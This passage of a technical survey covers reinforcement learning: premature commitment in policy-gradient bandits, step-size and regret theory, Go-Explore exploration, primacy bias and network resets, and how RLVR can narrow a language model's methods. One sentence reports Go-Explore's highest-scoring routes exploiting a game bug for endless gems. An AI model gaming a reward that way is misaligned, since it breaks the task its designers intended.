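Smaller steps reduce the risk because the worse action must be drawn more times in a row before it becomes nearly certain. They don't eliminate the risk, and the expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of draws.

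After drawing the better action once, the learner can still commit to the worse one. Starting from $\theta = -1$, that draw raises $\theta$ to about 6.4, where the worse action has a probability of only 0.16%. But if the learner then draws the worse action, the update divides by that probability and lowers $\theta$ by about 625.

Chung and colleagues simulated the same two-action problem, again with a baseline of −1, running the learner 100 times at each of three step sizes for 200 draws per run. It ended on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. Larger steps also made it settle sooner. Because 200 draws are too few to establish that a run will never recover, the claim of permanence depends on the proof.

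### Equal variance, different behaviour

A natural guess is that the low baseline fails because it makes the updates too noisy. Chung and colleagues tested this by comparing baselines that give exactly the same variance. In the two-action problem the variance is lowest at $b = 1-p$, and it rises equally on either side. If the better action has a probability of 10%, the lowest-variance baseline is 0.9, and baselines of −1.1 and 2.9 are equally noisy. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ changes as follows:

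| Baseline | After the worse action (90% of draws) | After the better action (10% of draws) | Average change | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −1.2 | +21 | +1 | 44 |
| 2.9 | +3.2 | −19 | +1 | 44 |

With the low baseline, nine draws in ten push the policy towards the worse action, and the average update is positive only because of a rare large jump towards the better one. Each draw of the worse action makes such a jump rarer. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With the high baseline, nine draws in ten push the policy towards the better action, which they call non-committal behaviour.

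They proved that the outcome changes at one unit below and one unit above the lowest-variance baseline. If the baseline is more than one unit below this value, the learner may settle on the worse action forever. If it is within one unit, the policy converges to the better action. If it is one unit or more above, the policy is sure to come arbitrarily close to the better action at some time, but it isn't guaranteed to stay there.

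With three actions, even the lowest-variance baseline can fail. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and began with a policy that picked the best action only 0.6% of the time. The lowest-variance baseline can then be below 0.7, so drawing the second-best action makes that action more likely, and some runs converged to it. With any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1, every draw favours the best action, and the policy is certain to converge to it despite the higher variance. When all three actions began with equal probability instead, the lowest-variance baseline performed very well, although a baseline set below it still failed in some runs.

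The pattern also appeared in a small maze of four rooms, where the agent had to pass through rooms with goals worth 0.3 or 0.6 to reach one worth 1. Lower baselines made policy entropy fall faster, and the lowest left agents unable to reach any goal in time. (A later section explains how reinforcement learning can cause a similar fall in language models.) Agents with higher baselines earned better returns but never quite settled on the best route. The same baselines made little difference in this maze with the plain gradient, and Chung and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

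They trace the problem to on-policy learning, because a bad update leads to worse data, which leads to more bad updates. If the learner instead samples actions from a separate policy that gives every action enough probability, and corrects the updates for the difference between the two policies, the natural gradient converges to the best action with any bounded baseline. The minimum probability may shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. A reward for high entropy also keeps the policy from becoming certain of any action, including the best one.

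### Speed against certainty

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a number. Imagine that the learner draws the same action $a$ every time, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be the probability it gives that action at draw $t$. The committal rate is the largest power of $t$ at which the chance of doing anything else dies away:

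$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty \right\}.$$

If the chance of another action falls as $1/t$, the rate is 1. If it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite.

The critical committal rate is 1, for the same reason that simulated annealing can cool too fast. If the chance of another action at draw $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the probability that the first $T$ draws are all $a$ is $1/(T+1)$, which goes to zero. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$, the probability never falls below one half. Mei and colleagues proved that a learner is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. This condition isn't sufficient, since a learner that never changes its policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

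With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate. The plain gradient has a rate of exactly 1, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. In the two-action example, each draw of the worse action lowers $\theta$ by at least $\alpha$ under the natural gradient. Under the plain gradient, it lowers $\theta$ by $\alpha p$, so $p$ falls only as $1/(\alpha t)$.

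This reverses the ranking of the two methods when the learner has to estimate the gradient from its own draws:

| | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | Reaches the best action, with an error that shrinks as $1/t$ | Reaches the best action, with an error that shrinks exponentially |
| Gradient estimated from one draw at a time | Reaches the best action in the long run | May settle on a worse action forever |

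Mei and colleagues show that this trade-off extends beyond these two methods. To converge quickly on the best action, a learner has to commit quickly when it draws that action. Without outside information about which action is best, it will commit just as quickly when it draws a worse one. It can therefore be certain to reach the best action, at a rate no better than $1/t$, or it can converge faster but with some positive probability of failure. It can't achieve both results, and it may achieve neither. The formal theorem covers learners that commit at the same rate to the best action and to at least one worse action, and for which drawing the best action every time leaves that action at least as probable as any other history of draws would.

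With a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, the learner learns quickly and is certain to settle on the best choice, but setting that baseline requires the kind of information the learner is supposed to discover. Mei and colleagues leave open whether another on-policy method could avoid the trade-off between speed and certainty without that information.

Their remedy is to accept the risk and run the fast method several times. If each run fails independently with probability $f$, all $n$ runs fail with probability $f^n$, so the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the acceptable risk. At a failure rate of 22%, four runs reduce the risk to about 0.2%. At 64%, 11 runs reduce it to below 1%. The method also requires identifying the best run, which is easy in a bandit. It works much less well when nearly every run fails in the same way. Lehman and Stanley saw 37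 failures in 40 runs in their hard maze, and at that rate it would take about 60 runs to get the risk below 1%.

Mei and colleagues also suggest that the trade-off explains why TRPO and PPO are sensitive to the random seed. This is plausible, but both algorithms normally use baselines and limit how much each update changes the policy, and the theorem's simple version of the natural gradient does neither.

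A larger limitation is that the analysis assumes noiseless rewards, so one draw reveals an action's exact value. The failures come entirely from which actions the learner happens to draw. Mei and colleagues leave open which of their conclusions hold when rewards are noisy.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) partly fills this gap. It uses the policy's current expected reward as the baseline, so drawing an action makes it more likely only if its reward exceeds that average. In the two-action problem, the baseline is then $p$, and drawing either action increases $\theta$. The paper proves that the natural gradient with this baseline reaches the best action with probability one, at a rate of $1/t$, even with noisy rewards. The updates have unbounded variance with or without the baseline, so the baseline helps by making them less aggressive. However, the proof assumes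 that the learner has access to the true expected rewards and uses them to set both the baseline and the step size. A real learner has to estimate the baseline from the rewards it has received. If it has only drawn an action that gives a reward of 0, its estimate is 0 and it gets no signal to change.

### The plain gradient gets there eventually

*Small steps no more* (2025), by Mei and colleagues, proves that a policy trained with the plain gradient converges to the best action with probability one, for any constant step size and even with noisy rewards. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same average reward. Earlier guarantees needed very small steps, below about 0.00007 in the paper's test problem.

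The first part of the argument shows that the learner can't draw a single action forever. Suppose it drew only action $i$ after some point. Each update to $i$ is proportional to the chance of drawing something else, and those chances would have a finite sum if the other actions had stopped appearing. All the parameters would then stay finite, so every action would keep a probability above some fixed minimum. The learner would therefore go on drawing the other actions, which contradicts the assumption. A similar but longer argument shows that the best action must be among those the learner keeps drawing, and that its probability tends to one.

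The experiments show that this is little help in predicting how close a run will get to the best policy in a given number of draws. The test problem had four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each run lasted a million draws. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. With a step size of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best policy at the end, and another recovered after a long period of almost no progress. With a step size of 1,000, three in ten were still far from the best policy at the end. Among the runs that didn't stay stuck, those with larger steps ended much closer to the best policy.

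The paper says that the reason for these longer plateaus is unclear. The two-action example with a baseline of −1 shows one likely contributor. If the learner starts from even odds with a step size of 100 and draws the worse action first, which happens half the time, $\theta$ falls by 50 in one update. The chance of drawing the better action is then about 1 in $5 \times 10^{21}$. At a billion draws per second, the learner would wait more than 100,000 years on average, even if that chance fell no further. The theorem still applies because the later updates are so small that the chances of escape add up to infinity.

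Chung and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient converges to the better action when there are only two, but they also saw the policy stay near a worse action when the baseline was negative.

### How small do the steps have to be?

Since large steps can cause impractically long waits, several recent papers ask which step sizes keep regret low. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a version of the plain gradient in which time runs continuously and the randomness becomes a smooth noise process. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in average reward between the best action and the next best, and $n$ the length of the run. With two actions and reward noise of standard deviation 1, any step size $\eta$ slightly below $\Delta$ keeps regret logarithmic. With $k$ actions, Lattimore proves that a step size of at most a constant times $\Delta^2/\log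 n$ keeps regret within a constant multiple of

$$\frac{k \,\log k \,\log n}{\eta}.$$

Learning is much slower when the step size has to scale with $\Delta^2$ instead of $\Delta$. If the two best actions differ by 0.01, the step size has to be nearer 0.0001 than 0.01.

Some reduction of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose two good actions have noisy rewards averaging 1 and 0.99, and many other actions have an average reward of 0. Both good actions gain probability quickly, but whichever gets a slight lead by chance gains faster because the learner draws it more often. By the time the bad actions have little probability left, one good action has nearly all of it, and that may well be the one with the average reward of 0.99. In Lattimore's words, the process "picks a winner". With a step size larger than a constant times $\Delta^2$, regret in this problem grows linearly with the length of the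 run.

Lattimore's lower bound is compatible with the proof that the plain gradient always reaches the best action. The bound requires the number of actions to be at least proportional to $\log(n/\Delta)$, so for a fixed number of actions it applies only to runs up to a certain length, which grows exponentially with the number of actions. The policy can still move away from a worse action it has come to favor, but the number of steps this takes may be exponential in the number of actions.

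Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that the same continuous-time process converges to the best action at any constant step size. They also showed that when the noise has standard deviation 1 and the gap between the best action and every other action is $\Delta$, regret is logarithmic in the length of the run if the step size is below $2\Delta/k$. If the gaps are unequal but the noise is equal, the limit depends on the smallest gap.

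That looks far less restrictive than Lattimore's condition, but their bound contains a fixed term that grows exponentially with the number of actions. With ten actions, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and half the permitted step size, this term is about $4 \times 10^{14}$, so the bound is uninformative for runs with fewer steps than that. The true regret could be much lower.

A second paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), extends the upper bound to ordinary step-by-step learning. For ten actions with the same two gaps and a million draws, the bound requires a step size of about 0.000005. Since rewards are at most 1, a million such steps can move a parameter by only about 5. The regret bound is again larger than the greatest possible regret. The theory doesn't yet offer a step size that is both provably safe and practical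 for a problem of this size.

Lattimore also describes work by Baudry and colleagues, who found a small error in an earlier proof of logarithmic regret. They showed that when the step size is above about $3.3/(k-1)$, regret on some problems eventually grows at least as fast as $n^{2/3}$, even though the gap between the actions is large. A learner that is certain to reach the best action can therefore still accumulate large regret along the way.

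### When one decision depends on another

Bandits leave out delayed consequences, which can make the plain gradient far slower even when luck plays no part. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, gave the learner the exact gradient and started it with equal probability on every action. They then constructed a problem with at most three actions in each state, where a state is a situation in which the agent has to choose. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes a reward $k$ steps ahead count $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, so roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. With $|S|$ states and a step size of $\eta$, the number of updates needed to get within 0.07 of the best average value is at least

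$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The result covers discount factors above 0.96 and a large enough number of states.

The states form a chain, and the learner can't discover the right action in one state until it behaves well in earlier ones. Until then, the right action looks worse than the alternatives, so its probability falls. When it does look best, the update is still proportional to that small probability, so recovery is slow. Meanwhile, the same thing happens in later states.

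Li and colleagues show that the time for each main state is at least roughly the time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one main state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take at least roughly 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

As in Arthur's second table, the premature convergence here involves no historical accident, because every run from this start would follow the same path. Li and colleagues designed the chain as a worst case, so ordinary problems may be much easier.

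With exact gradients, the natural gradient avoids this trap. The number of updates it needs doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only polynomially with $1/(1-\gamma)$. Li and colleagues see this as support for methods such as PPO. But Mei and colleagues' results are a reason to avoid the natural gradient when the learner has to rely on its own samples, because the large steps that let it leave a wrong preference quickly also let it form one quickly.

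### Which commitments are permanent?

Whether a learner can return to the better action depends on how fast its chances of trying that action shrink.

| Learner | Return to the better action | Degree of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, after dropping the better action | Never happens | Absorbing |
| Natural gradient with a low fixed baseline | Possible at every draw, but may never happen | No absorbing state, but escape is not certain |
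| Plain gradient after a large wrong step | Certain, after a possibly enormous wait | Metastable |
| Plain gradient in Li and colleagues' chain | Certain and predictable, but extremely slow | Beyond the budget |

A learner that uses the natural gradient can get stuck on the worse action forever, much as simulated annealing can stay in a trap if it cools too fast. In the example with a step size of 1, a learner that has drawn the worse action ten times in a row has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of ever drawing the better one.

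Rounding in computer arithmetic can make a slow return to the better action impossible. The common 32-bit format stores positive numbers much smaller than $10^{-45}$ as zero. In the example, the natural-gradient learner's probability of choosing the better action reaches that limit after about 100 draws of the worse one. With the plain gradient and a step size of 1,000, a single bad first draw lowers $\theta$ by 500 and the better action's probability to about $10^{-217}$. The theorem still guarantees a return in exact arithmetic, but a program that stores the probability as zero will never choose the better action again. Enforcing a minimum probability for every action prevents this, and it also shortens the wait when the arithmetic is exact.

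## Why do agents in larger environments miss better behaviour?

An agent may play a long game badly because it has never come across better behaviour, so it has had no chance to learn it. Or it may have come across better behaviour many times, but its neural network could no longer learn from it. These two problems can produce the same score but need different remedies. More exploration does little if the network can't learn, and even a network that can still learn needs the agent to receive the rewards first.

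### Rewards the agent never finds

Suppose an agent must get through $n$ rooms, each with two doors. One door leads onwards and the other, the exit, ends the attempt. The exit from the first room gives a reward of 1, the other exits give nothing, and the correct door in the last room gives 100. An agent that chooses doors at random gets through all the rooms with probability $2^{-n}$. With 20 rooms, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

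Long before that, the agent learns about the small reward, which it gets in half of its early attempts. Once it takes the first exit 99% of the time, it reaches the end only about once in 52 million attempts. Leaving early is the better choice given what the agent can do so far, because going on is worth more than 1 only if it gets through the other 19 rooms more than 1% of the time. That requires choosing the right door about 78% of the time in each room, but the agent can't learn those choices from reward until it first reaches the end.

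Rewards are sparse if the agent rarely receives any, and deceptive if following them leads away from the best behaviour, as rewards for closeness to the goal did in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. The Atari game Pitfall has both problems. It has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so agents learned to stand still or walk back and forth near the start. Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, requires hundreds of precise actions between rewards. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard reinforcement learning agents scored 2,500 or less on it after up to 22 billion frames of play.

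### Detachment and derailment

The usual remedy was an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching places the agent has rarely visited. The best agents with such a bonus averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, but none scored above zero on Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two reasons bonuses fall short.

Detachment means losing track of a promising place. An agent might start each attempt between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, collecting bonuses, then enters the east maze by chance and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers bonuses, but the agent has already used up the ones on the way there. Its network has probably also forgotten the route, so the agent is unlikely to return.

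Derailment happens when an agent fails to return to a place it remembers. Most agents explore by adding random actions throughout an attempt, including on the way back to that place. If a route takes 100 precise actions and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it 0.6% of the time. Reducing the randomness makes the return more reliable, but the agent then explores less once it arrives.

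### Returning first, then exploring

Go-Explore separates the return from the exploration. It groups similar situations into cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has reached. In the simplest version, a cell is a screen image shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring cells that seem promising, such as those it has rarely visited. Every cell keeps some chance of selection.
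2. Return to that cell by restoring a saved state of the game, with no random actions on the way.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with the saved state and the actions that led there. For a cell already in the archive, keep the new route if it scores higher, or if it is shorter with the same score.

In the chain of 20 rooms, an agent that restarted from a random room it had already reached, and made one door choice per restart, would need about 420 choices on average to get to the end. If it always restarted from the furthest room it had reached, it would need about 40.

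This stage uses no neural network and produces only fixed lists of actions, which fail if the game behaves slightly differently. Ecoffet and his co-authors therefore trained a network on the routes. They started it near the end of a successful route and moved the starting point back whenever the network matched the route's score. Training succeeded in 40% of attempts that used a single route, and in all five attempts that used ten routes each. The researchers also had to remove some routes by hand, because in 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that supplied endless gems.

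Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, improved the method and gave these average scores:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells chosen with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore without saved states, cells chosen with knowledge of the game | 97,728 | 20,093 |

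These were very large advances at the time, on two games where years of work had brought little progress. Agent57, an algorithm published shortly before, also beat the human average on every Atari game, but under easier, mostly deterministic test conditions.

The cells chosen with knowledge of the game recorded the agent's room and position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also its level and keys. These cells raised the score about 40-fold in Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold in Pitfall. Results therefore depended heavily on someone knowing which differences between situations mattered, as they did for novelty search.

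A test with a simulated robot arm is better evidence that returning first helps in itself. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and was rewarded only for succeeding. An agent with exploration bonuses used the same cells as Go-Explore but found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. After the second stage of training, Go-Explore's policies placed the object correctly in 99% of trials.

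### Can it work without saved states?

Restoring a saved state is easy in a game emulator but impossible in the physical world. The first Go-Explore results started a debate about whether they could fairly be compared with those of other agents, most of which had to cope with randomness throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that many practical systems, including most robots, first learn in a simulator. They saw no reason to forbid saved states during training if only the finished policy has to handle randomness.

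Another version of Go-Explore works without saved states. It trains a network to travel to a chosen cell by following the best known route, one cell at a time. As the table shows, this version scored well below the one with saved states but far above earlier algorithms, so Go-Explore's success didn't come only from restoring the game. By the end of training, the network had also discovered over four times as many new cells as random actions had.

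With any method of this kind, there are some situations that an agent can't reliably return to and explore from. In poker, for example, no sequence of actions ensures that the agent will hold two aces.

### When the data are there but the agent can't use them

Many agents keep their past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step in the environment. Raising it lets an agent learn more from each experience, which is useful when experience is hard to collect, but it also increases the influence of the earliest data.

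Early experiences have more influence because they spend longer in the buffer. If the agent draws one stored experience at random per step, by step $T$ it will have drawn the experience from step $i$ about $\ln(T/i)$ times on average. After a million steps, this average is about 9.2 for the 100th experience and 0.7 for the 500,000th.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested how much harm this can do in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they used SAC (soft actor-critic), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. They collected 100 experiences, updated the agent 100,000 times on them, and then trained it normally. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new experiences.

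Nobody would train an agent that way in practice, so another experiment used a more realistic nine updates per step. The agent again performed poorly. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent with the same settings. This second agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance.

The failed agent's experiences were good enough to learn from, even though a poor policy had collected them. If they had been useless, the fresh agent should have struggled too. The failed agent did poorly because of the state of its networks after learning from those experiences in the order they arrived. This is path dependence in a strict sense, because the same experiences led to a different result when an agent learned from them together instead of one after another.

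The fresh agent also kept collecting new experiences, which its better policy presumably made more useful, so the comparison doesn't show that the old data were sufficient on their own. Training a fresh agent only on the old buffer would separate the effect of the old data from that of the new experiences.

Another agent, DrQ, learned nothing on a task that rewarded it only for balancing a pole upright, even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. The problem had looked like a failure of exploration until Nikishin and colleagues found these successes in its buffer. Checking the buffer for successes is therefore a quick first test. If there are none, the agent needs better exploration. If there are some, training a fresh network on the same buffer can show whether the old network is the problem.

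### Resetting the network but keeping the data

The remedy that Nikishin and colleagues propose is to give some or all of the network's layers new random weights at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. The agent loses what it has learned in those layers but can relearn it from its whole history. They tested this on three algorithms:

| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
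|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots, sensor readings | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots, camera images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The Atari scores are relative to human performance, and the maximum on the robot tasks is 1,000. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs, with each method using its best settings. Resets improved scores by 26% to 34%, although the uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap. The gains were larger at higher replay ratios, and at 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score.

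Performance drops after every reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer at each reset made the results much worse, so the recovery depends on the stored data. Resets gave no major benefit on tasks that the agent already learned reliably, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

### Overfitting or runaway estimates?

Nikishin and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to overfitting, in which the network fits its first few experiences too closely. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, dispute part of this explanation. They point to the way the critic learns. For each experience, it moves its estimate of future reward towards

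$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q(s', a')$ is the critic's own estimate for the next state $s'$ and the action $a'$ that the current policy would take there.

The agent may never have tried $a'$ in that state, in which case no real reward corrects the estimate. If the estimate is too high, it raises the estimate for the current action, which can raise the estimates for other untried actions. Momentum in the optimiser amplifies the error. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no true value can exceed 100, but the critic's estimates can grow far beyond that.

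Hussing and colleagues repeated the heavy early training on a simpler task, with 1,000 experiences and up to 100,000 updates. The critic's estimates became extremely large even for actions in the training data. An overfitted critic should estimate those accurately, so this is good evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation. In ordinary training with 32 updates per step, the estimates also grew extremely large at arbitrary times, not just at the beginning.

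The primed agents could recover, but they needed many more samples to unlearn the inflated estimates. Agents with more early training generally took longer to recover. A few runs stayed stuck. In those runs, the responses varied in very few independent directions, which may explain the failures in the original experiment. The two experiments used different tasks and amounts of early data, so the later result doesn't prove that Nikishin and colleagues' agent would eventually have recovered.

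To prevent the runaway growth, Hussing and colleagues rescaled the critic's last hidden layer so that its outputs $\mathbf{x}$ always have length 1:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}.$$

With this change, an agent began learning immediately after 100,000 early updates. In a broader set of robot tasks, the method performed as well with eight updates per step as ordinary resets did with 32. Combining the method with resets at 32 updates per step gave the best average results, so inflated estimates weren't the only problem.

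Resets also failed on a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, where agents did no better than chance. The rescaled critic learned these tasks well without resets. Hussing and colleagues suggest that resets work only if the policy earns some reward before each reset. Otherwise the buffer still lacks the data that the new network needs to learn.

### Dormant neurons

Part of a network can also become mostly inactive during training. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) called a neuron dormant if its average activity, divided by the average for its layer, was zero or below a small threshold. In agents playing Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and faster at higher replay ratios.

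The main cause seems to be that the critic's targets change with its own estimates. The number of dormant neurons fell when the researchers trained an image classifier on fixed labels, but rose when they repeatedly shuffled the labels. It also rose in agents learning from a fixed dataset, where the targets still changed, and fell when the researchers fixed the targets too.

Neurons that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. Removing them didn't affect the network's performance, so they weren't contributing to the policy. But a network with many dormant neurons was less able to learn. It got worse when Sokar and colleagues trained it to imitate a good agent, while a fresh network kept improving.

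Their remedy, ReDo, gives dormant neurons new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. If a neuron was completely inactive, this leaves the network's output unchanged, so the agent doesn't have to relearn everything. The method resembles Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation. On 17 Atari games with one update per step, ReDo did better than resetting a layer, though resets tend to help more at higher replay ratios. Reviving randomly chosen neurons instead made performance collapse.

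### The costs of resets

A temporary collapse may be harmless in a simulator but unacceptable for a machine already in use. Resets also rely on a large buffer of old experiences, which becomes harder to store as training gets longer. Relearning takes computation too, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that larger networks need more of it.

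*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) warns that a reset may permanently destroy useful structure the network has developed. It also finds that plasticity can partly recover by itself as new data arrive, so a reset may sometimes discard a network that would have improved anyway. Higher replay ratios required more frequent resets. The right interval between resets depends on the task, and *AltNet* (2025) lists choosing it automatically as future work.

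### Do newer networks still need resets?

Extra network capacity seems to help only if the agent can keep using it. When Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of an Atari agent's layers, its performance improved only slightly and the share of dormant neurons stayed about the same. With ReDo, the wider networks did improve.

Newer designs control the size of the network's weights and signals to keep it trainable. SimbaV2, from Lee and colleagues, rescales both to a fixed length and adjusts the rewards so that the critic's targets stay within a limited range. On 57 simulated control tasks with one update per step, it averaged a normalised score of 0.848, compared with 0.807 for BRO, an earlier method that uses resets. SimbaV2 continued to improve with larger networks and more updates, without resets.

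Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, obtained a similar result with a simpler change. They started with CrossQ, an algorithm that normalises the signals between layers, and found that its weights grew faster at higher replay ratios. This made each update less effective, as with the large weights described earlier. Keeping the weights of two layers at a fixed length let the agent train stably. On 25 tasks, it was competitive with BRO with five updates per step instead of ten.

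Both results show that an agent without resets can match or beat one that uses them. They are weaker evidence that adding resets wouldn't improve the agent, because the agents compared differ in several other ways. The tasks are also simulations in which the agent receives exact readings of its surroundings.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that resets still helped when those readings were noisy. They trained SAC on three simulated robot tasks with resets, with layer normalisation (a common way of rescaling signals), with both, or with neither. Averaged over the tasks, resets alone scored highest at all three levels of noise in the readings, and their advantage over plain SAC grew with the noise. When the noise affected the robot's actions instead, resets combined with layer normalisation did better than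 resets alone.

The agents' ability to learn fell most sharply early in training, but the worst failures came from runaway value estimates. In the noisiest version of the four-legged running task, plain SAC's estimates grew enormously and the agent didn't recover. The remedies helped more on some tasks than others. None improved the final score on the easiest task, and on a humanoid walking task all four versions did about equally badly at the highest noise level.

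The study is small, with five runs per setting, and layer normalisation is a weaker constraint than those in SimbaV2 or Palenicek and colleagues' method. The study therefore doesn't contradict their results, but it leaves open whether those results hold in noisy environments. Training the newer agents on the same noisy tasks, with and without resets, would test this directly.

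## Does reinforcement learning narrow what a language model can find?

Reinforcement learning usually makes a language model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. It can also make some correct methods so rare that the model almost never uses them again. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the training can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't before. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and the model normally earns a reward only for correct ones.

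### Learning from a group of answers

The best-known RLVR method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It is a simpler version of PPO. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers:

1. Pick a problem and have the model write several complete answers, called rollouts. Eight is a common number.
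2. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. Change the weights so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A rule called clipping discourages large changes in a single update.
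5. Repeat with other problems and new rollouts from the updated model.

If a share $\hat\rho$ of the group is correct, the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts are

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat\rho}{\hat\rho}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat\rho}{1-\hat\rho}},$$

as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show. With one correct rollout in eight, the correct one gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group.

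### How a rare correct method disappears

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group will be wrong with probability $0.98^8$, or 85%. A 95% chance of at least one success would take about 149 rollouts.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the group produces no reward signal, so the failure doesn't directly lower the problem's success rate. But all problems share the same weights, so training on easier problems can strengthen habits that don't work on the hard one, and the hard problem rarely supplies a success to counteract them. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related failure in a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained on mathematics problems it rarely solved. Its few early successes came from a handful of problems, and ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed towards those problems.

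Reinforcement learning can also favor a common method over a rarer one that earns the same reward. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A 1% of the time and by method B 4% of the time, and otherwise fails. If we treat the methods as actions in a bandit, the average update to each correct method is proportional to its current probability, so B gains four times as fast at first. By the time the total success rate reaches 99%, A's share of the correct answers has fallen from 20% to about 0.8%.

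This calculation assumes very large groups, in which A's probability falls only slightly, from 1% to about 0.8%. Chance matters much more in groups of eight, because 92% of the first groups contain no example of A. An early run of B can then commit the model to B, which is the committal behaviour described earlier.

If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 2% to 0.01%, it is very hard to restore with the same training method. At 0.01%, the model would produce about one success in every 1,250 groups of eight attempts. If training visits each problem once per pass through the data, one success would take about 1,250 passes on average. Recovery is still possible unless the sampling settings exclude successful solutions entirely, but it is beyond any normal training budget.

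One response is to give the model hints during training so that it succeeds more often. In Kim and Barke's experiment, hints delayed or prevented the collapse. But hints can favour the wrong method. In one of their simulations, the hints favoured answers worth 0.5 over answers worth 1. Training on samples generated with these hints, without correcting for them, got stuck at 0.5, while training without hints eventually found the better answers.

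### What pass@k measures

To detect a loss of rare methods, researchers compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Take a test with two problems. Before training, the model solves one 2% of the time and the other 30% of the time. Afterwards the rates are 0.01% and 90%. The averages over the two problems are:

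| Answers sampled per problem ($k$) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
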